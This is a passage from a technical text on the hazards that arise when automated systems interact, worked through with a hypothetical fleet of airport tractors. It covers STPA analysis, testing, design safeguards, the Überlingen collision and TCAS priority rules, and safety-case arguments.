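3. The estimate has risen because the scheduler counts the time tractors spend stopped after an alarm as travel time.
4. The number of people on the walkway does not affect the scheduler's choice, because it never receives that information.

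The team does not need to foresee the low autumn sun to discover this. Roadworks or snow on the service road could have the same effect, and the missing information would be the same in each case. Two requirements follow:

- The scheduler must not send a tractor along a route where it would meet people in its path more than 0.1 times an hour, the rate that the safety analysis assumes.
- The scheduler must receive recent counts of people on every route, including routes that no tractor is using, and must treat a route without a recent count as closed.

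The counts have to cover unused routes because a tractor's detector can count people only where the tractor drives. If the airport relied on the detectors, it would have no figures for the walkway until tractors were already using it. The requirements do not specify whether to use fixed cameras or door sensors. Leveson and Thomas advise against choosing a solution this early, because the team may then overlook a better one. The airport would need a separate rule for its occasional deliveries along the walkway.

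Analysts use STPA to look for reasons a controller might receive wrong information, but its general list of causes includes little about the typical errors of learned components. Larwood and colleagues' method can help with these errors. They draw the work of people and machines in parallel lanes and mark each point where information passes from one to the other. Wherever an AI system provides information to a person, the analyst considers how often the output is acceptable, whether the errors follow a pattern, and whether the same input always gives the same output. The analyst also considers small changes in the input, uncertainty, and inputs near the edge of the ODD, then traces each possible failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

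The same questions are useful when one machine passes information to another. For the tractor's monitor, the question about patterns matters most. Ten false alarms an hour would slow traffic a little on every road if they were spread over the whole airport, but can make the scheduler avoid a road if they all occur there.

### Extensions for several controllers

Standard STPA mostly examines one controller's commands at a time. Johnson's MIT doctoral thesis, *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (2017), added steps for controllers whose decisions depend on one another. His guidance describes four ways coordination can go wrong and nine elements of coordination for the analyst to check. He applied it to plans for flying unmanned aircraft alongside military and civil traffic.

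In later work at MIT, *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023) consider two controllers that can each give or withhold the same two commands. The analyst checks when each of the 2⁴ = 16 combinations would be hazardous. A similar list covers the order in which the commands start and end.

Take the earlier case of a tractor halfway across an aircraft crossing with a loader just beyond it. Suppose he is standing so close that the tractor would reach him before its carts had cleared the crossing. The planner can give or withhold the command to keep moving, and the emergency brake can give or withhold the command to stop. This gives four combinations:

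| Planner | Emergency brake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep moving | No command | The tractor may hit the loader |
| Keep moving | Stop | The commands conflict, and the tractor hits the loader or blocks the crossing |
| No command | Stop | The tractor blocks the crossing |
| No command | No command | The tractor coasts until it hits the loader or stops on the crossing |

None of the four is safe, so a rule about which command has priority would only replace one hazard with another. The team has to prevent the situation. For example, it could extend the fire-lane rule to aircraft crossings, so that a tractor enters a crossing only if there is room to clear it. The loader could still walk there later, but the situation would be much rarer.

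The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten controllers with two commands each have 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million. Kopeikin (2024) developed an algorithm that keeps this number manageable by starting at a more abstract level, and automates part of the search. His method, STPA-Teaming, looks for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. For the tractors, there would be a gap if the supervisor and the planner each relied on the other to check that the road was clear before a stopped tractor moved off.

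STPA-Teaming also covers nine features of teamwork, including shared authority, controllers that join or leave during operation, and changing connections between them. Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions described in the aerospace literature. They found that interactions were more complex in systems not yet in service than in systems already in use, but they say their sample does not represent all systems.

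Standard STPA already lets an analyst include another controller's command among the circumstances that make a command unsafe. The extensions therefore mainly make it harder to overlook a combination of commands, but they also make the analysis longer.

### Checking functions in pairs

Comparing every function with every other is simpler and can also cover physical effects. Ten functions form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, few enough for a team to discuss each one. For each pair, the team can ask whether the two functions command the same actuator, share a radio frequency or a stretch of road, change each other's data, or pursue conflicting goals. This check could have found both problems between Uber's and Volvo's braking systems.

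Comparing systems in pairs is less reliable for longer chains of effects. When the team compares the monitor with the scheduler, it may note that alarms lengthen trips, which looks like a delay rather than a danger. When it compares the scheduler with the detector, it may note that a new route changes how many people the detector has to find. The hazard becomes clear only when somebody connects the two notes. One way to do this is to draw each effect as an arrow between functions and follow the arrows to look for chains and loops.

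### Why nobody can test every combination

A paper analysis can show that a hazard is possible, but the team still needs tests to find out whether the real software behaves that way. It cannot test everything. If ten systems have five modes each, such as normal, degraded, starting, stopped and faulty, they have

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

joint states. At one simulated minute per state, running at normal speed, testing them all would take almost 19 years on one computer, or about a week on 1,000 computers. So a large company could perhaps test each joint state once.

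But many interaction hazards depend on what happened before. There are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, ordered sequences of two joint states. At one minute each, they would take the same 1,000 computers about 180,000 years. Reproducing the scheduler's switch to the walkway would require even longer sequences, because the scheduler switches after several slow trips in a row. The five modes are also a simplification, since "degraded" could mean anything from a few drops on the lens to heavy rain.

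Testers can instead cover every combination of modes for each pair of systems. Ten systems form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations, which makes 1,125 in total. Each test sets all ten systems at once and so covers 45 combinations, which means a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all. These tests are good at finding conflicts between two systems, but they can miss a hazard that requires three systems to be in particular modes or a particular sequence of earlier events. The team can use the causal scenarios from STPA to choose tests for those hazards.

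### Simulating the combined system

In a combined simulation, the team runs the scheduler, planner, monitor and brake software together in a model of the airport. Each system's output has to affect the others, as in the hospital simulation by Vaid and colleagues.

If the team only replays last year's travel times, the scheduler may choose the walkway, but its choice won't affect the replay, so the team can't see what would happen there. To reproduce the hazard, the simulation needs low sun that causes false alarms, a supervisor who takes time to release a tractor, and people on the walkway. It also has to run long enough for the scheduler to change its estimates.

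The team should measure more than collisions. On the walkway, a tractor drives at an undetected person only once in 200,000 hours, so a simulated fleet of 100 tractors running day and night would take nearly three months to produce one such event. The team can find the problem much sooner by counting encounters, because in ten hours the fleet would meet about 500 people in its path instead of 100.

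A combined simulation can reveal effects that nobody predicted, but only if it includes their causes. For example, if the simulated cameras are never dazzled, the tractors stay on the service road and the test shows no problem. The simulated supervisor may also be more attentive than a real one would be after thousands of false alarms.

### Injecting an error into one system

In error injection, testers introduce a fault into one system and observe how the others respond. For example, they might remove a mechanic from the detector's output and check whether the emergency brake stops the tractor.

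The error has to resemble one the component would really make. Suppose the testers remove the mechanic from single camera frames chosen at random. Software that tracks people from frame to frame may fill these gaps, so the tractor passes the test. A real detector is more likely to miss a crouching mechanic in many frames in a row. At 5 metres a second, the tractor travels 10 metres during a two-second gap. Testers can copy the length and circumstances of such gaps from errors recorded in earlier trials.

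It also matters where the testers inject the error. Deleting the mechanic from the detector's output shows how the planner and brake react to a miss, but not how often the brake would miss the same person. The detector had found this mechanic, so the picture is probably easy for the brake's classifier too. Even if the brake stopped the tractor every time, the result would apply only to easy pictures. To look for shared failures, the testers should change what the sensors receive, for instance by adding rain at dusk, so that both components have to deal with it.

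A useful test continues after the testers remove the error. Suppose they simulate a week of false alarms on the service road, and the tractors keep using the walkway after the alarms stop. The testers would not see this if they ended the test with the last false alarm.

### Evidence on how well STPA works

Leveson and Thomas claim in their handbook that, in many comparisons with older methods such as fault trees and HAZOP, STPA found every causal scenario the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Leveson developed STPA, and the handbook summarises these comparisons without giving their numbers.

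A project sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) provides a more detailed evaluation. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports the views of about 20 specialists from the FAA, EASA, NASA, Brazil's aviation authority and the International Civil Aviation Organization. The specialists learned STPA, applied it to real systems that had already gone through the standard safety process, and found flaws that the earlier teams had overlooked. The project then compared the results with problems that had emerged in service, which neither group had known about. This comparison is the most persuasive part of the evaluation because the specialists could not work backwards from a known answer.

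The remaining findings are weaker because they come from surveys of participants' opinions, which cannot measure how many more hazards STPA finds or how many hours it takes. Most participants believed that STPA would have caught the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current methods, but they said so after discussing what had gone wrong, and a flaw is easier to find once it is known. The evaluation is also not independent, since Thomas co-wrote the handbook and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors.

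The extensions have similar support. Johnson compared his results with an official hazard analysis and found additional hazardous scenarios. Kopeikin applied STPA-Teaming to crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together and found causes that a previous analysis of the same system had missed. In both cases, as in the FAA project, a new analysis followed an existing one, so some of the extra findings may come from the additional time and attention rather than from the method. A fairer test would give several teams the same system and number of hours, assign the methods at random, and count how many known flaws each team found from a list withheld from them.

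The cost is also uncertain. The handbook describes STPA as much cheaper than older methods, but Thomas and Van Houdt write that a team typically needs an experienced facilitator, and becoming one usually takes years of practice on large projects. An airport that buys a few tractors may not have one.

### No probabilities, and much left to the analyst

A common objection to STPA is that it gives no probabilities. The airport's target is a rate per hour, and a list of scenarios cannot show whether the tractors meet it. The list can also be long, and a team with a limited budget needs to know how likely each scenario is. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking the scenarios by the losses they could lead to, but this puts a remote chance of a death above a frequent cause of minor injuries.

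STPA is still useful to a team that calculates probabilities, because it can show which quantities to estimate. For the tractors, one is how often sun, roadworks or snow will slow travel on the service road enough to make the scheduler choose the walkway. Other scenarios are harder to quantify. One participant in the FAA project thought that assigning a number to human performance was misleading because it neglects the context in which people act. It may be better to change the design to remove such a scenario than to argue about its probability.

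The result of an STPA also depends on the analyst, who decides where the system ends, which controllers to include and which circumstances to consider. FMEA and HAZOP depend on judgement too, but in STPA a single early choice, such as leaving out the scheduler, can remove a whole group of hazards from the analysis. Each entry in an STPA links back to a hazard and a loss, which helps a reviewer check the listed entries more than it helps them find missing ones.

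The airport can get a rough idea of what is missing by having two teams analyse the tractors separately. Suppose one finds 20 hazardous scenarios, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. If the teams' findings are independent, the estimated total is

20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together the two teams have found 25 different scenarios, so about five are still missing. But teams with similar training may overlook the same difficult scenarios, just as separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. If so, more than five are missing. A small overlap between the lists is therefore a clear sign that the analysis is incomplete, but a large overlap may only mean that the teams think alike.

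## Reducing interaction hazards by design

Once the airport knows that its scheduler can send tractors onto the staff walkway, it can change the routes, the messages between systems or the way it approves new software. Some measures make an interaction impossible, while others only slow it down or help people notice it. The airport should usually try measures that prevent the interaction first, although each can create a new hazard.

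### Removing the connection

Two systems that cannot affect each other cannot create an interaction hazard. The airport could remove the walkway from the scheduler's map and have a person plan the occasional delivery there. It could also give the scheduler a fixed table of travel times, so false alarms no longer change the routes.

Removing a connection also removes any useful information or protection it provided. With a fixed table, the scheduler would keep sending tractors down a road blocked by snow, and the queue might reach an aircraft crossing. Uber lost a layer of protection this way when it switched off Volvo's emergency braking. Moving Uber's radars to another frequency was a better solution because it removed only the interference.

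Engineers can also remove one connection and overlook another. Even if they delete every message between the monitor and the scheduler, the two still affect each other through the traffic on the road.

### Giving one controller the final say

When two systems need the same actuator, designers can let a single controller command it. On the tractor, the planner and the emergency brake would send requests to a small program. Only that program would operate the brakes, so the brakes would never receive conflicting commands.

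However, if this program fails, neither the planner nor the emergency brake can control the brakes. The program should therefore be simple enough to verify, like the safety layer in a Simplex design. The brakes should also engage automatically if its signal stops, although this could leave a tractor stopped on an aircraft crossing.

Teams of language-model agents provide some evidence on central control. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks: web browsing, financial analysis, crafting objects in Minecraft, office work, fixing software and working at a command line. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

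- *Independent:* agents work separately, and a program joins their answers without comparing them.
- *Decentralised:* agents debate with one another until they agree.
- *Centralised:* a coordinator divides up the work and checks the results.
- *Hybrid:* a coordinator does the same, but the agents also exchange some messages directly.

The study covered 260 combinations of model, design and task set, with the same prompts, tools and computing budget for each design. The last column of the table is calculated from the average success rates.

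| Design | Error amplification in the agents' work | Average success | Failure rate compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

The figure of 17.2 is an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced, and does not mean that independent teams got 17 times as many tasks wrong. Kim and colleagues put the increase in failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. They also found that error amplification did not significantly predict success once they accounted for other features, such as efficiency. The 17.2 is also hard to interpret because the paper records no coordination failures for independent teams, which do not coordinate.

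Central checking reduced some errors. Centralised teams left out necessary context in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% for independent teams. But whether a coordinator improved the final result depended on the task. In financial analysis, which splits easily into separate questions, centralised teams succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 34.9% for single agents. In Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, centralised teams succeeded 28.2% of the time, compared with 56.8% for single agents.

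There are good reasons to doubt that these results would carry over to an airport. Centralised teams averaged 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. Agents working on a document can usually take that extra time, but if each extra turn took a second, a tractor moving at 5 metres a second would travel about 100 metres before they finished. Office agents can also often correct a mistake and try again, which is not possible once a tractor has hit something.

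The coordinator also has less to check in a physical operation. In the study, it could look for contradictions between the agents' answers, but at the airport it would depend on the sensors. If every detector missed a mechanic, their reports would agree and the coordinator would find no contradiction. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks lack real-world feedback loops and long-term dependencies, which are both central to the walkway hazard.

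### Agreement among several controllers

Designers can avoid relying on one controller by having several decide together. *Byzantine fault tolerance*, a method from distributed computing, lets a group reach agreement even if some members behave arbitrarily, for example by sending different answers to different members. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes using it for AI systems.

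To tolerate f faulty modules, the group needs at least 3f + 1 modules, of which 2f + 1 must approve a decision. With one faulty module, that means three approvals out of four. Any two groups of 2f + 1 modules must share at least

(2f + 1) + (2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1 members.

Suppose a group has 3f + 1 modules, at most f of them faulty, and adopts a decision only when 2f + 1 modules approve it. Any two sets of 2f + 1 modules share at least f + 1 members, so at least one shared member is sound. Because a sound module does not approve two conflicting decisions, the group cannot adopt both. If all f faulty modules do not respond, the other 2f + 1 can still decide.

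The guarantee holds only while no more than f modules are faulty. Suppose each of four perception modules is wrong in 1 encounter in 100. If their errors are independent, two or more are wrong together in about 1 encounter in 1,700. But if half of each module's errors come from rain at dusk, which makes all four wrong at once, they are all wrong in at least 1 encounter in 200. Using seven modules to tolerate two faults would not help, because the rain would affect all seven. deVadoss and Artzt recommend isolating the modules from one another and varying their designs, training data and suppliers. However, the experiments with object detectors showed that different designs still share many errors.

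Modules can also agree on a wrong answer. In an example from deVadoss and Artzt, four of a car's five modules identify an object as a plastic bag. The fifth mistakes it for a person and votes to brake, but the others outvote it and the car continues. If the fifth module had been right, the same vote would have led the car to hit someone. Emergency braking is safer under the affirmative rule, which lets any one module stop the vehicle.

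The method works best with ordinary programs, because working copies give the same answer to the same input. Two working detectors may disagree about a dim shape, so the tractor needs a fallback for when too few modules agree. The method also requires several rounds of messages, which delay the decision. A better use at the airport would be to have four servers record which tractor has reserved an aircraft crossing, so that a single faulty server could not give the crossing to two tractors at once.

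### Fixing priority in advance

If two controllers must both be able to give commands, designers can decide beforehand which command takes priority. This resolves conflicts as long as everyone knows the rule and follows it. Aviation has decades of experience with such a rule in the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). The TCAS versions described here use handwritten rules rather than machine learning, so they are a precedent for coordination but provide no evidence about the reliability of learned components.

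TCAS contacts the transponders of other aircraft, normally within 14 nautical miles, and estimates when each will be closest. It first warns the pilots about nearby traffic. If the danger continues, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb or descend, between 15 and 35 seconds before the predicted closest approach.

*Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)* explains that when both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate over a data link so that their manoeuvres complement each other. Each system checks whether the other has already chosen a direction and, if so, chooses the opposite one. If both choose the same direction at the same time, the aircraft with the higher transponder address changes its choice. It does not matter which aircraft changes, provided both systems apply the same rule.

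*ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to its member states, describes the wider order of priority. Warnings about the ground or sudden wind changes take priority over TCAS, and TCAS takes priority over the air traffic controller. Below about 1,100 feet, TCAS no longer instructs pilots to descend. Once a pilot reports a manoeuvre under a resolution advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the controller's instructions.

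### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 carrying 60 passengers were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The sequence of events below comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the final report of the German accident investigation bureau (BFU).

| Seconds before collision | Event |
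|---|---|
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew tells the controller that it is descending under TCAS |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |

The two TCAS units had coordinated correctly, but both aircraft descended. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, and the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

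According to BFU, the immediate causes were that the controller noticed the conflict too late and the Tupolev's crew manoeuvred against the resolution advisory. The underlying causes included incomplete and partly contradictory rules from ICAO, national authorities, the manufacturer and the operators. The air traffic control company had also tolerated having only one controller at work during quiet periods at night.

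ICAO had already circulated training guidance in 1997 telling pilots to follow TCAS if a controller contradicted it. ICAO explained in its letter that the controller may not know about the resolution advisory. At Überlingen, the crew's report reached the controller 23 seconds after TCAS had issued its instructions.

Ignoring a resolution advisory also weakens the other aircraft's protection. The second aircraft's TCAS has selected a direction that complements the first aircraft's expected manoeuvre, which restricts its remaining options. ICAO warns that this can leave the second aircraft's TCAS less effective than if the first aircraft had no TCAS.

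### What changed after Überlingen

Within two months of the Überlingen collision, ICAO wrote to its member states, asking them to make sure airlines trained and tested their crews on following resolution advisories. The letter also cited a near collision over Japan in January 2001 that had injured passengers and crew. The Japanese investigators had recommended stronger warnings against manoeuvring in the opposite direction, but their report came out eleven days after Überlingen.

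The software changed more slowly. European observers had found that TCAS was poor at reversing its instructions when one aircraft did not follow them. Engineers proposed a correction in 2004, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a US Federal Aviation Administration centre tested the revision in simulations designed to expose its limits (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2018). Version 7.1, published in 2008, allows more reversals, so that an aircraft following its instructions can change direction if the other aircraft is not following its own.

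Version 7.1 also replaced the instruction "adjust vertical speed" with "level off". Some pilots had responded to the old instruction by climbing or descending faster. In comments published by EASA, Boeing supported the additional reversals but objected that levelling off could cause excessive manoeuvres and unnecessary further advisories.

Neither change ensures that crews follow TCAS instructions. The aviation journalist David Learmount reports a later case in which a Boeing 767 crew disregarded a TCAS instruction to descend and climbed as the controller had told them to. The other aircraft was also climbing, as TCAS had instructed, and the two passed 400 feet apart vertically and half a kilometre horizontally. According to guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, some incompatibilities between TCAS and air traffic control would remain after version 7.1.

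For the tractor, the usual order could be emergency brake, planner, then scheduler. Like TCAS near the ground, the brake may need exceptions for places where stopping is dangerous, such as an aircraft crossing. It should also notify the planner and the supervisor as soon as it acts, so that neither gives a conflicting command by accident.

### Contracts for messages

An *interface contract* specifies what a message may contain and how the receiving system must use it. It covers the permitted range of each value, when the message must arrive, the sender's confidence level and how long the information remains valid. Contracts mainly prevent errors that occur when data is passed on without its uncertainty or when the receiver misinterprets it.

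The scheduler currently receives only one travel time for each trip, so it cannot distinguish a two-minute stop after a false alarm from two minutes of slow driving. The contract below separates them, with invented values.

| Field | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Service road 4 | Must be on the airport's list of approved roads |
| Driving time | 360 seconds, give or take 5 | Must be between 200 and 1,200 seconds, with a stated error |
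| Time stopped by alarms | 120 seconds | Includes waiting behind another stopped tractor; does not count as driving time |
| Tractor's condition | Degraded by low sun | Normal, degraded or unknown; the scheduler does not learn from "unknown" |
| Time of sending | 2 seconds after the trip | The scheduler rejects messages sent more than 10 seconds after the trip |
| Validity | 30 minutes | If no newer trip arrives, the scheduler returns to the standard time of 360 seconds |

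Without the contract, the scheduler's estimate rose past the walkway's 375 seconds. With the contract, each trip updates the estimate to

0.8 × 360 + 0.2 × 360 = 360 seconds,

and the tractors stay on the service road. The validity rule also prevents a slow estimate from surviving into spring because no tractor has used the road since autumn.

The contract does not prevent every move to the walkway. Snow could make the driving time itself longer than 375 seconds, so the scheduler still needs the separate rule that closes any route without a recent count of people. The contract also creates a new problem, because a scheduler that ignores stopped time may keep sending tractors into a queue. The scheduler should therefore use stopped time to decide when to hold tractors at the terminal.

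A message can also meet its contract and still be wrong. If the pole camera reports an error of 0.1 metres when the real error is 2 metres, the tractor will give the camera's data as much weight as data from its own laser scanner. The airport has to test whether the stated errors match the real ones, especially in low sun.

### Limits and automatic halts

Limits on rate and authority restrict how much one system can change before anyone checks the result. Suppose the scheduler may move only five of the 100 tractors to a new route each hour. After the first move, the fleet would meet

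95 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.5 = 12 people an hour,

compared with 10 before and 50 if every tractor moved at once. The limit doesn't break the loop, but it gives the supervisor time to notice it.

A limit can also prevent a system from responding to danger, as Uber's braking limits did in Tempe. The airport should therefore limit how quickly the scheduler can open a busier route, but not how quickly it can close one.

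An automatic halt suspends an activity when a measurement passes a threshold. The airport might suspend automatic routing if the fleet meets more than 20 people in an hour. If it normally meets an average of 10 an hour and encounters are independent, chance alone would cause a halt about once in 630 hours, or every 26 days. If the whole fleet moved to the walkway, the count would pass the threshold after about 25 minutes.

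What the halt does matters as much as when it happens. It should make the scheduler stop learning and return to the last approved routes, rather than stop every tractor where it stands. Tractors on crossings should continue until they are clear. The supervisor would also need to find the cause before restarting automatic routing, or the same loop could begin again.

### Approving changes together

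Every measure so far relies on assumptions that a software update can invalidate. Suppose the monitor's supplier retrains it to catch 95% of missed people instead of 90%, but the new version raises a false alarm every five hours instead of every ten. In the supplier's tests, the remaining hazard falls by half. But the fleet now has 20 false alarms an hour, and if each takes the supervisor two minutes, they take up 40 minutes of every hour. Longer waits for release would also lengthen the queues on the service road.

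Joint approval means checking every system that could be affected when one system changes. Before installing the new monitor, the airport would repeat the combined simulation with the current scheduler and planner, and the people responsible for those systems would have to approve the result. This is meant to catch wrong assumptions about other systems and changes to the data they rely on. The airport first needs to know which systems it has. In the cover note to JSP 936, the MOD asks defence organisations to identify their AI applications and components in use, in development and planned. The airport would also have to record which systems exchange data or share equipment and roads.

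Aviation applies a similar principle to new collision avoidance systems. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* permits a successor, ACAS X, as an alternative to TCAS version 7.1 that remains fully interoperable with it. ACAS X reduced near collisions by about 20% in simulations, but this would be of little benefit if the new system could not coordinate with those on existing aircraft.

The scheduler is harder to approve because it changes its estimates after every trip. The airport can approve a range of estimates, such as travel times between 300 and 480 seconds on the service road, and require a new check only when an estimate falls outside this range.

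Joint approval can also delay an urgent correction. If Waymo had needed months of approval before correcting its cars' behaviour around school buses, the cars might have kept passing stopped buses. The airport should therefore be able to impose a lower speed or close a route immediately, while it tests the permanent correction. It should first check that the restriction doesn't send the tractors somewhere more dangerous.

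## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Before the tractors start work, someone with the authority to decide has to accept or refuse the residual risk. That person has test results from each supplier and a list of hazards from each analysis, but still needs to know how often a tractor will drive toward a person whom every safeguard has failed to detect.

### The tractor's figures together

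The rate is the product of four numbers: how often a tractor meets a person in its path, the share of those people the detector misses, the share of misses the monitor fails to catch, and the share of what is left that the emergency brake also misses. If each component does as well as its own tests suggest, the result is

0.1 × 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00000001 times an hour,

which is ten times better than the target. But rain at dusk can defeat the detector and the brake together, and the scheduler can send tractors along the staff walkway. The table adds these two problems separately and then together. The detector misses 1 person in 10,000 and the monitor catches 90% of the misses in every row.

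| Case | People met per hour | Share the brake misses | Hazard per hour | Compared with the target | In a fleet of 100, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 0.1 | 1% | 0.00000001 | 10 times better | Once in 114 years |
| Walkway only | 0.5 | 1% | 0.00000005 | 2 times better | Once in 23 years |
| Shared failures only | 0.1 | 20% | 0.0000002 | 2 times worse | Once in 6 years |
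| Both | 0.5 | 20% | 0.000001 | 10 times worse | Once in 14 months |

A team that studied only the walkway would find that the tractors still met the target. The effects of the two problems multiply, making the hazard a hundred times as frequent as first estimated.

The last two rows also assume that the brake misses 20% of the people the monitor fails to catch, just as it misses 20% of everyone the detector misses. Out of 100 people the detector misses, the monitor fails to catch 10 and the brake misses 20, and the table assumes that 2 people are missed by both. If the same conditions cause both to fail, the brake could miss all 10 people the monitor fails to catch, and the rate on the walkway would be 0.000005 an hour, fifty times the target. If the brake and the monitor never missed the same person, the rate would be zero. Only tests that run all three components on the same difficult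 encounters can narrow this range.

Keeping the tractors off the walkway lowers the rate to 0.0000002, which is still too high, so the airport would also have to reduce the shared failures.

### How a safety case joins the evidence

A safety case has to justify believing one row of this table over another. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure. A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false. *Evidence*, such as a test result, establishes facts, and an *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim.

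For the tractors, the top claim might be that a tractor drives at an undetected person less than 0.0000001 times an hour. That is too vague to check unless it also specifies the airport, the approved roads, the weather limits and the software versions. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends including these details in the claim, along with who has authority over the system and what level of risk is acceptable. Smaller claims about the encounter rate, the detector, the monitor and the brake support the top claim, each with its own evidence.

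The argument may be flawed even when all the evidence is sound. The brake did miss only 1 person in 100 in its supplier's tests, but the first estimate wrongly applies that figure to the people the detector has missed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering dependence, common-cause failure and "mismatched validity boundaries". The boundaries would be mismatched if, for example, a detector test from dry service roads were combined with a brake test from a covered hall.

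Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that learned components make such arguments hard because traditional assurance requires engineers to understand a critical component's behaviour almost completely. They consider this infeasible for machine learning, so they want the assurance case to put as little trust as possible in the learned component and more in the safeguards around it. In a position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they argue for "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". They want engineers to treat the learned component as an untrusted black box, check it from outside, and assess the whole deployed system, including failures that come from complexity and close coupling between its parts.

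This fits the tractor well, since its worst figure comes from two interactions, not from a poor detector. But Bloomfield and Rushby concede that a safeguard which has to perceive its surroundings may itself need AI. They ask for such safeguards to be diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the components being checked. The experiments with object detectors showed how much error diverse components can still share, so the case for a tractor with a learned brake depends on measuring how much error the brake shares with the components it checks.

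Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies, most of them about safety cases for AI, and sorted the claims and arguments they found. Some claims are that a system is safe, either outright or compared with another system. Others, including the claim about the tractor, hold only within stated limits or depend on the system being unable to do something harmful. One of the arguments, the *barrier argument*, relies on several independent safeguards, as the first estimate does.

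The review found three common weaknesses. Many cases do not define what level of risk is acceptable. When a case claims that a system is "no worse" than another, it is often unclear whether anyone had shown the other system to be safe. Many cases also do not state how independent, recent or reproducible the evidence is. At most 10% of the studies connect the claims to monitoring after deployment.

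An argument for safety can easily overlook interactions, as one of Lee and colleagues' examples shows. It argues that a document-evaluation system is safe because each of its four layers of safety measures meets its criteria and the developers have verified the interfaces between them. Someone using the same reasoning would have approved the airport's scheduler, because the monitor affected it through queues on a road, which no list of software interfaces would include. Lee and colleagues do say that this kind of deduction needs stable premises and is rarely enough for behaviour that emerges in use.

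### Putting the doubts on record

People who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they can easily favour evidence that supports it. Many methods therefore require them to record *defeaters*, which are specific reasons to doubt the case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false, such as recordings in which the detector and the brake repeatedly miss the same loaders in the rain. An *undercutting* defeater removes the support for a conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false. For example, if the team discovers that it used the detector itself to pick out the test clips with people in them, the test is no longer good evidence that the detector works, although the detector may still work.

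The team can answer a defeater with new evidence or by changing the system. If it can do neither, the doubt stays in the case, and whoever accepts the residual risk accepts that doubt too. In Bloomfield and Rushby's account, the aim is an *indefeasible* argument, which means the team has considered the possible doubts so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the decision. This standard is demanding for the tractors, because the walkway hazard was new information of this kind.

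A team needs to explain a dismissed doubt as fully as an accepted one. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording the reason for each decision and the assumptions behind it, so that a reviewer can reopen the question if those assumptions change. For example, the team might dismiss a doubt about snow because the airport parks its tractors when it snows. If a new manager changes that rule, a reviewer can see from the entry that the doubt applies again.

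*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) says some of the challengers should come from outside the developer, since developers have blind spots about their own systems. At the airport, a supplier's engineer may hesitate to question the supplier's test, and a baggage loader may know that everyone uses the walkway when it rains.

Researchers disagree about whether finding and answering a doubt should add confidence in an argument or only restore the argument to where it was before. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes both positions. One method that treats answered doubts as added confidence reports how many have been answered, so a case with 20 doubts and 18 answers scores "18 out of 20". But a team could reach 98 out of 100 by adding 80 trivial doubts and answering them all, without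 making anyone safer. *Defeater Cards* warns of entries that inflate confidence in this way.

### Whether confidence can be a number

Confidence in a safety case is different from the risk the case describes. Barrett and colleagues compare it to confidence in a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sun, and such predictions have come true 19 times out of 20, we can be 95% confident in the forecast. For the tractor, the target is a rate per hour, and the confidence is the probability that the argument for meeting that target is sound.

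A developer can make a weaker safety claim to justify more confidence in it. For example, the claim that a tractor will never drive at an undetected person is nearly impossible to support, so the developer could instead claim that this will happen less than once in a million hours.

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence for part of a safety case for *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models. It argued that a model could not give meaningful help to cyberattackers, and the part they examined had seven components, all of which had to hold. They used two methods. One multiplies the confidence in the components, and the other adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1. To reach 95% overall, each component needs about 99.3%:

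0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95 and 1 − 7 × 0.007 ≈ 0.95.

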